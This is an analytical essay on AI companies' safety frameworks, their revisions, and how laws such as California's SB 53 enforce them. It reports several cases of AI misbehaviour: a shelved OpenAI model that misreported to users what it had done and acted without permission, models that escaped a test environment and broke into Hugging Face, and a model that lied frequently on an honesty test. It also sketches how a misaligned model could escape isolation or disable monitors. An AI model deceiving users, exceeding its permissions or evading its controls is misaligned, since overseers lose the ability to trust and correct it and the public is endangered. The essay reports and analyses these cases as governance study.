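Its main example is biology. Claude models now pass most of the biology tests that Anthropic can run quickly, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high, because a model that answers questions well may still be of little use to someone struggling with real equipment. Anthropic calls the space between these conclusions a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long trial in a working laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available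 by the time such trials finish.

The thresholds for AI research caused similar problems. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks of any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold.

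The old policy worked at ASL-3 despite its ambiguity. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a line, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and was able to implement them. The next level was more difficult. Anthropic cites a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies. A company cannot keep applying stricter safeguards in every uncertain case if those safeguards are impossible to implement.

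Anthropic also gave political reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty weakened its public case, and the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. It considered defining the higher levels to be easy to satisfy, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that staff have an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so could force a costly pause. Korobkin's drivers similarly tended to believe that their own speed was reasonable. Removing the penalty might therefore make assessments more candid, but it also means they have fewer consequences.

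### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some earlier requirements became industry recommendations, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic committed unilaterally to keep at least its ASL-3 protections on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It said it would adopt stronger measures if competitors did so or if it had a clear lead. It also promised a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards where the cost was comparable.

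The new policy replaces the implied duty to stop with two public documents. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic describes as public but not binding. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes the dangers of Anthropic's models, the protections in place and the reasons for proceeding. If Anthropic decides to proceed partly because competitors' models already create similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

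The Risk Reports are substantial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has more than 20 subsections on a single threat, that of a model acting against its developer's intentions in high-stakes settings. Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", and devotes a subsection to Claude's review of the assessment. A specialist can challenge an argument like this in detail. But the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, such as when a report involves a very capable model and Anthropic has heavily redacted the text. Version 3.2, in April, also let the Trust request a review and approve the reviewers.

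Parts of the Roadmap are easier to check. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for breaking its own biological and chemical filters that would match or beat the outsiders it pays to try. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounty programmes it had run between April and September. The goal had a deadline and a comparison, which is more than most framework clauses include. However, Anthropic designed both the automated system and the bounty programmes, and it judged the result itself.

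Readers soon found an ambiguity in the new threshold for AI research. It applied to a model that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". This could have meant doubling the rate at which AI improves, or merely doubling how much each researcher gets done. The difference is large. Suppose that the rate of progress depends on research labour L and computing power C as

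rate ∝ L^0.4 × C^0.6

The exponents are only illustrative. A model that doubles researchers' productivity multiplies the rate by 2^0.4, or about 1.32. To double the rate, it would have to multiply their productivity by 2^2.5, or about 5.7. A model that tripled productivity would be well past the threshold if the threshold means doubling productivity, but well short of it if it means doubling the rate.

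Anthropic resolved the ambiguity in version 3.1, in April, by choosing the reading that makes the threshold harder to reach. It considered the change a clarification, and it may have meant this all along, but a company that had meant the other reading could have made the same edit. By August it had replaced the threshold again, partly with the test based on the cost of replacing its research staff.

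Version 3.1 also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it deems a pause appropriate. In 2023 Anthropic had a duty to pause, with an exception, but the latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), leaves the decision to the company's discretion.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Most news coverage described version 3.0 as a retreat. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that it broke promises other people had relied on, although he thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep them. His evidence is largely how employees had described the policy. When a critic complained that it did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the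 forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast.

Hubinger has since defended his remark, saying he meant that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. The distinction is sound, since a speed limit can be clear even if the council changes it the next day. But "commitment" is an odd word for a line that the company can move at will, and someone deciding whether to work for Anthropic or campaign against it would mostly have wanted to know whether the lines would stay in place.

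Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They disliked the change at first, especially the loss of the pause clause, because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They accepted it after reading more closely. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the exception had made all its commitments conditional in principle. If Anthropic had kept the clause and then used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that each extra risk was small. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do. But they noted that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework", since it still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its redactions.

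The two accounts differ most over how much the old exception allowed. Mowshowitz points out that it applied when a competitor had passed a threshold first, so that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would be small. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to pass one first. His argument is stronger, because the old exception would not have helped a company that was ahead of its rivals. Version 3.0 does require more of Anthropic when it has a clear lead. However, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic would decide whether a few months is a clear lead.

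Some people outside Anthropic welcomed the change on the merits. The researcher davidad thought that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement, but no longer did. Sam Bowman of Anthropic conceded that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop, and argued that the new commitments offered more transparency that others could verify.

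Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it by arguing that nobody yet knows enough to choose binding commitments wisely. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky has also said he has a document describing when he would consider a unilateral pause a good idea. If so, somebody at Anthropic has written down something like a threshold for pausing, and the public cannot read it. The National Security Agency's threshold for covered models is also not public, but an executive order at least requires the agency to have one.

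### The same clause at three companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their frameworks within months of Anthropic's. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches the "High" level in any of them, the model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's statute.

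The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, uses "critical capability levels" rather than High and Critical. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release.

To compare the three, suppose each company has a model that has crossed its biological threshold, with a filter that stops 98 of every 100 expert attempts to extract dangerous instructions.

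| Company | Relevant clause | What the company must do | Who decides whether 98 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep at least ASL-3 protections on such models | Keep its filters, access controls and security running, with no fixed success rate | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment | Hold the model back if 98 is not sufficient | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
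| Google DeepMind | Release the model generally only after a governance body finds the safety case adequate | Write the case and wait for approval | A body inside Google |

Anthropic's clause is the easiest to check, because an outsider might notice if the company switched its filters off. It is also the least demanding, because Anthropic only has to keep what it already has. The other two could in principle stop a release, but OpenAI could release the model at 98, or at 90, without contradicting its framework if its leaders thought that figure was sufficient. People do dispute what OpenAI's text requires, as they did over GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026, and the stakes are higher now that SB 53 gives such documents some legal force.

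OpenAI committed to confirming internally and showing externally that its safeguards are sufficient, which gives outsiders something to examine. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both also allow for competitors' behaviour. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly and judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind has warned that its own adherence may depend on whether others adopt similar protections. Anthropic's critics therefore had fewer companies to cite as better examples.

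### Scoring the documents and the promises

Researchers have tested these commitments by grading the texts and by looking for evidence that companies kept them. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so companies could not earn a high score just by copying one another. Few frameworks quantified the risk the company would tolerate or clearly specified when it would stop development.

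The criteria measure how much an outsider could hold a company to. A company with a low score isn't necessarily careless. It may have good practices that it hasn't written down, and the aviation industry learned what to write from decades of accidents.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) classified what the framework demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows, and compared the risks it covers with a large public catalogue of AI risks. They found that it asks OpenAI to evaluate only a small minority of those risks. They concluded that it guarantees no mitigation because it also allows the chief executive to deploy systems with very dangerous capabilities. They treat a commitment that the company can override as no guarantee, which is a fair reading of the text but doesn't predict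 how often the commitment will be overridden.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration, starting in July 2023. The researchers wrote a detailed scoring guide for each commitment and searched for public evidence that the companies had met it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

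Some companies may have received those zeros because they protected their model weights badly. Others may have protected them well but disclosed nothing, perhaps because details of security measures can help attackers. Wang and colleagues could not distinguish these cases from public evidence, and neither can anyone else outside the companies. They recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify.

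### The model OpenAI did not release

None of this research covers the autumn of 2026, when two companies held models back at some disadvantage to themselves. OpenAI's case began with a written threshold, the Critical level for cybersecurity in its framework. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached this level. By 1 September it had more evidence, and *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model, with suitable tools, could discover new flaws and work out how to attack "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive the Critical rating, for which the framework required stronger safeguards during development and before release.

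"Many" and "well-protected" leave room for interpretation, and OpenAI interpreted them against its own immediate interest. This counts against the expectation that companies will always read their thresholds in their own favour. But OpenAI also had something to gain, since a Critical rating advertises how capable a model is. It was also already rewriting the framework, as it had told the public on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

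On 28 September OpenAI went further and scrapped the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (*The Wall Street Journal*), reports that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, but that researchers had raised concerns during internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

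The published framework contains no such bar. Its three tracked categories cover a model's capabilities, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behavior. The framework does mention deception in a list of arguments OpenAI might use to show that a capable model is under control, one of which is that the model has shown sufficiently few signs of deceiving people. Whoever reads the test results must judge how few is sufficient. Jain's explanation relied instead on a comparison with the previous model, a sensible test that is not among the framework's thresholds.

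OpenAI more or less confirmed this on the same day in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper adds that the company is still "working on a framework to codify these practices". People inside OpenAI therefore seem to have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra by judgement, before the company had finished writing the rule. They had tests and the older model's results to go on, as well as intuition. The written threshold had worked earlier, on a different danger.

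Anthropic slowed down nine months after deleting the language that had implied it would. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The written policy may have played some part, although Amodei presented the delay as a choice. Anthropic had activated a section of the policy shortly before its stock market debut, according to a mid-November *Financial Times* report relayed by Techkoll's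 *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

Mowshowitz promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in a race this close, but whether that is "extended" depends on who interprets the word.

These episodes are good evidence that AI companies sometimes show restraint voluntarily, even without a precise threshold, but much weaker evidence that the frameworks cause it. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra with the same test results, an outsider would have struggled to show that it had broken any published commitment. A business planning to use the model in October could not have learned from the framework how much deception would keep OpenAI from releasing it.

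Anthropic was in the same position in June, when it could not find out which safety standard would satisfy the Commerce Department. Loose wording makes it hard for a developer to predict what an official will do, and for the public to predict what a developer will do. OpenAI gave the public a reason on the day of the decision, while Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic none. But Anthropic could negotiate with the officials every day for two weeks, and its customer could sue them. People who disagree with how a company interprets its own framework usually can't do either.

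Amodei wants some of these decisions to be set by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This repeats the 2023 commitment without its safety levels, so stopping depends only on what the company believes. He also announced a more precise, experimental measure. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Anyone who knew when training ended could count the days, but Anthropic will decide which models advance the frontier.

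## When the law makes a company's own wording binding

Before 2026, a US developer that failed to follow its own safety framework mostly risked embarrassment. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gave the state's Attorney General power to sue over such a failure. The law requires large developers to write down their own capability thresholds and safeguards and then follow them, because the Legislature did not set any itself.

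### Duties, deadlines and fines

The central duty in *California SB 53* (2025), as archived in AGORA, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The act sets no minimum standard for any of the ten.

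| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Review the framework | At least once a year |
| Publish a material change to it, with a justification | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on a new model, summarising its risk assessments | Before or at deployment |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

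A large developer that breaks its framework, misleads people about it or misses a report can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue. The act does not define what counts as one violation, so a company that ran a model for thirty days without a promised safeguard might have committed one violation or thirty. According to the California State Assembly, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

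The same amendments added an exception for false or misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exception covers only statements, so a company that fails to follow its own framework because it sincerely misread it has no matching defence in the text.

A company's duty to follow its own framework is close to a bright-line rule, since the company either complied or did not. But a court can apply that duty only as precisely as the company wrote the framework.

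### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The law's first public test came five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, explains that the company was not certain the model had reached the High level but could no longer rule it out, so it assumed that it had. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking evaluations, including one in which it completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

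OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists safeguards for a model at that level, including protection against misalignment. A misaligned model that is good at hacking might escape the isolated environments where OpenAI runs it or disable the systems that monitor it.

According to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without these protections. OpenAI did not claim to have met the misalignment requirement. It conceded in its system card that its monitoring of internal use, which reviews the model's activity afterwards, could not prevent harm in the way a formal safeguards report would demand. It argued instead that the requirement did not apply. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when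 High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction.

Both sides can find support in the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025:

| Part of the framework | Wording | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber capability | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" | The Midas Project, since autonomy is not a condition |
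| Heading above those safeguards | "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines" | OpenAI, since guidelines may bend and each answers a particular risk |
| Risks from High cyber capability | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model could bypass OpenAI's controls | OpenAI, since this risk needs both capabilities |
| Entry on long-range autonomy | "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" if a model is High in any tracked category | The Midas Project, if the entry applies before a model has such autonomy |
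| Heading above that entry | "Potential response" | OpenAI, since a potential response is not a promise |
| Appendix on misalignment | Lack of autonomy is one of five claims that can show the risk is low | The Midas Project |

OpenAI's best argument rests on matching safeguards to risks. The framework describes two dangers from a High model: that attackers will use it, and that it will bypass OpenAI's own controls. Only the second involves misalignment, and the text mentions long-range autonomy as part of it. If that danger cannot arise without autonomy, a safeguard against it seems pointless for a model that lacks autonomy.

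However, the list of safeguards requires protections against misuse for external deployment and protections against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. This was the obvious place to make autonomy a condition too, but OpenAI did not do so. The appendix is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It allows the company to satisfy the misalignment requirement by showing that a model cannot act autonomously, and it names tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence. If the requirement never applied to models without that autonomy, OpenAI would almost never need to show this.

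The Midas Project's reading is therefore better, although the wording is less clear than some critics thought. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". But AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review from well before the dispute, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating with the qualifier "probably".

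Even on OpenAI's reading, the model had to lack long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that it had not demonstrated such autonomy on proxy evaluations, and that internal experts agreed. In the system card, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this. It also mentioned "improved long-horizon autonomy" when describing the hacking results, and reported that government testers saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. However, the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI had assumed the dangerous hacking capability was present because it was uncertain, but it assumed long-range autonomy was absent despite being uncertain about that too.

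### What the Attorney General did

In February, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office would not confirm or deny to Nolan that it was investigating. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that the office was then adding to its in-house AI expertise. The office's public moves against OpenAI came after July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

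The break-in revived the February dispute. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that experts asked whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The models had bypassed the kind of control the disputed passage mentions. OpenAI could still argue that running models in a test is not "large-scale deployment", another term the framework leaves open.

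Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November. The department's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports the state's claim that missing safeguards led to the break-in.

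The suit also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is far older than SB 53, and it is a standard, because a court must decide whether an interference with the public's rights is unreasonable. Bonta could win on that claim without proving what OpenAI's framework meant. The allegation that OpenAI misled the public might fit either SB 53 or general consumer law. Either way, the meaning of the clause that the Midas Project raised in February remains unsettled.

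### Why a precise promise became riskier

Suppose two developers each release a model whose filters stop 95% of expert attacks. The first had promised never to release a model below 98%, while the second had promised "appropriate" filters. The models are equally safe, but the Attorney General has a simple case against the first developer and hardly any case against the second. A lawyer would therefore advise either company to use the word "appropriate" in its next framework.

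Real promises differ in the same way. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Midas Project article, Gallagher recounts that xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the threshold did not apply to coding models. Google, by contrast, had promised new safety evaluations when an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that its existing evaluations still applied, and later that it had carried out additional ones.

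SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI released its model. If it had been, the Attorney General could have started with two numbers and would only have had to rebut the excuse about coding. In a case against Google, a court would have to decide what "material" means, and perhaps which model was running.

The fine alone is a weak reason to redraft anything. Gallagher puts OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion, which is 730,000 times the maximum fine for one violation. A company that sells to governments and large businesses would probably worry more about the lawsuit itself, which would bring subpoenas for internal records and possibly a finding that the company had broken a safety law.

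Some evidence of vaguer drafting has appeared since January 2026. On 28 May OpenAI announced a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as its framework under the Californian law. The new framework's second tier of cyber capability closely follows the "High" level in the Preparedness Framework, and its third tier repeats the "Critical" level almost word for word, but it omits the safeguards attached to those levels. The Preparedness Framework requires misalignment protections at High and, at Critical, a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The new framework has one general section for every tier, in which OpenAI commits to "appropriate safety mitigations" and uses the word "appropriate" four times.

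In that section, OpenAI does promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. This promise could stop a release, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The February dispute was about internal deployment, which the document covers only "in some cases".

OpenAI says it has two documents because the new one explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, while the Preparedness Framework, which remains in use, covers practices that go beyond the law. This explains why there are two documents better than it explains the missing safeguards. Still, OpenAI has not said that it left them out to avoid liability, and a document written for two legal systems might be general for other reasons.

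Anthropic had separated its documents even earlier. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework with risk tiers but no binding mitigations, and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The Midas Project was a party to the February dispute, so its account of the companies' motives deserves some caution. But Anthropic still writes fairly exact terms into the voluntary policy, such as the threshold based on the cost of replacing its research staff. Both companies have kept their exact promises outside the enforceable document, as one would expect given the incentive, though two cases cannot establish the cause.

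The law still partly covers a promise that a company moves to a voluntary document. SB 53 also forbids developers from making misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk. If OpenAI advertised a safeguard in the Preparedness Framework and knowingly failed to apply it, Bonta could argue that the advertisement was misleading. OpenAI could then answer that it had acted reasonably and in good faith, a defence it would not have if the same promise were in its statutory framework.

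A court could make ambiguity less useful to a company by reading unclear terms against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with insurance policies. SB 53 requires courts to interpret the act liberally in line with its purposes, but has no such requirement for a company's framework. Reading unclear terms against the company would also do little about a phrase like "as appropriate", which is more an open grant of discretion than an ambiguous promise.

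A company can avoid the problem more simply by deleting an inconvenient clause. SB 53 requires it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but not to give advance notice or persuade anyone. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made much the same point when he called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing". OpenAI could apparently have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release.

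### Reports, audits and a stronger statute

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. Officials will learn of some incidents up to twelve days earlier than they would under California's ordinary deadline. But the developer will still have to decide first whether an event is reportable.

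Whether an incident must be reported depends heavily on the law's definition, as the Hugging Face break-in shows. The campaign involved more than 17,000 automated actions, KQED reports, and according to the California State Assembly it lasted several days and reached accounts on other online services. Yet Mission Local reports that the state found it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the act, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Separate categories cover harm on a catastrophic scale and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. The late amendments that reduced the fine also narrowed several categories to incidents that caused actual harm. If New York's officials read their definition the same way, the 72-hour reporting deadline would not apply to a similar break-in.

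Illinois goes further in moving interpretation away from the company. Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. If auditors check whether a developer followed its framework, they will have to decide what the framework means. An auditor reviewing GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to choose between OpenAI's reading and the Midas Project's, without waiting for the Attorney General to sue. According to the California State Assembly, a mid-2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have introduced auditors in 2030, after giving the industry time to grow, but the enacted law has no such requirement.

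An auditor can still check a company only against what the company wrote. Gallagher expects Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework because the framework is so easy to satisfy. Audits may even give companies more reason to write vaguely, since each exact term is a requirement that an auditor could find unmet.

Under OpenAI's August proposal, the Legislature would write the requirement instead of the developer. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to extend the law a month after the Hugging Face break-in. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents such as break-ins, and to strengthen security throughout development. If legislators put those duties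 in the statute, a developer could not remove them by editing its own framework, and a court would interpret the Legislature's words.

How much discretion this would remove depends on the drafting. In February OpenAI was already monitoring its internal use of Codex, but only after the fact, which it considered inadequate for preventing harm. That arrangement would satisfy a bare duty to "monitor" but not a duty to block a dangerous action before it takes effect.

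Tougher requirements would also cost money. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused delays and need substantial computing power. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned that such costs could create a "moat" around established companies, though he acknowledged that the protections may be necessary anyway. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would shield small developers as long as the new duties applied only to companies above it.

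OpenAI's June blueprint for Congress would codify the state laws SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 at the federal level, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, says the three states are moving the country towards a common baseline. A federal law that copied only California's design would extend the reward for vague drafting nationwide. Adding Illinois's audits would give an outsider a regular say in what companies' promises mean, but the companies would still write them.

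Gallagher would also take the writing of standards away from companies, and cites accounting as an example. American companies hire auditors, but the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit supervised by a federal regulator, writes the standards the auditors apply. AI has no equivalent body yet.

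## What enforcement requires under each design

A developer that breaks a safety requirement faces consequences only if someone finds out, proves it, has the authority to rule on it and is willing to impose a penalty. The developer may then ask a court to review the outcome. A requirement can fail at any of these steps, and the four designs discussed so far (a numerical rule, an executive standard, a voluntary commitment and a commitment made binding by law) tend to fail at different ones.

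### Detecting and proving a violation

An investigator with a developer's training logs could prove by simple arithmetic that a model had crossed a compute threshold, unless the total was so close to the threshold that the result depended on how recomputed operations were counted.

Knowing whom to investigate is harder, because developers keep these records private. Outsiders learned only from an Anthropic co-founder that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. If a developer crossed the threshold and kept quiet, outsiders would have little more than rough estimates.

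An official applying an executive standard needs access to the model, and under Executive Order 14409 the developer chooses whether to grant it. Without access, officials rely on tips. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the tip that led to the June letter to Anthropic reportedly came from Amazon, a major investor in the company and a supplier of its computing power. Officials did not have to prove to a judge that the tip was accurate before acting on it.

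Outsiders checking whether a company has kept its voluntary commitments often rely on the company's own documents. The Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex largely on what OpenAI had published about the model. A company that published less would have given its critics less evidence, so this kind of detection penalises companies for disclosing more. It also rarely uncovers what a company does with a model internally.

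Making a commitment binding gives the state ways to investigate what a company does. California's Attorney General can issue subpoenas, and SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they report serious dangers. The resulting evidence can show whether a safeguard was running on a given day, but it is less useful for establishing whether the safeguard was "appropriate", if that is all the company promised.

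### Deciding and punishing

A numerical rule leaves a court little to interpret, but a lawsuit can still take years. Officials can act much faster. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the June letter, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), so it suffered the consequences before anyone outside the government had considered its side.

Fast enforcement matters if a model is dangerous, but under current state law neither a numerical rule nor a binding commitment provides it. SB 53's fines come after the violation and do not take a model off the market.

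The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the executive order does not mention penalties, which may leave agencies room to create incentives for joining its framework. A developer deciding whether to decline a review therefore has to guess whether declining could lose it a large market or nothing at all. Under a voluntary commitment, the company judges its own conduct and decides what, if anything, to do about it.

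### How vague a command can be

US courts set some limits on vague commands. Fair notice requires that people be able to learn what is forbidden before the government punishes them for it. A leading case is *FCC v. Fox*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2012. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces a ban on "indecent" broadcasts during the day and evening. In February 2003 the television network ABC showed an actress's nude buttocks for about seven seconds. The FCC's guidelines at the time treated the length of such material as a key consideration, and the agency had once described 30 seconds of nude buttocks as "very brief".

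In 2004 the FCC announced that even fleeting material could be indecent. It applied the new policy to a scene ABC had broadcast in 2003 and fined 45 stations $27,500 each, nearly $1.24 million in all. The Supreme Court set the fines aside because ABC could not have known at the time that the scene broke the law. The Court left the FCC free to change its policy for future broadcasts and did not decide whether "indecent" was itself too vague.

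The void-for-vagueness doctrine goes further and lets a court strike down a law altogether. It guards against people not knowing what the law requires and officials enforcing it arbitrarily. Courts apply the doctrine less strictly to business regulation, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982). An Illinois village required shops to get a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that sold records and smoking accessories, argued that nobody could tell which items this covered.

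Flipside lost because it had to show that the law was vague in all of its applications, and some of its stock was plainly covered. The Court said the vagueness test is more lenient for economic regulation because its subject is often narrower and businesses can be expected to read the law before they act. Businesses may also be able to ask officials what the law means. Flipside's owner had asked, and the village attorney advised him to remove everything in one section of the store "for his protection". The test is stricter when a law threatens free speech or other constitutional rights.

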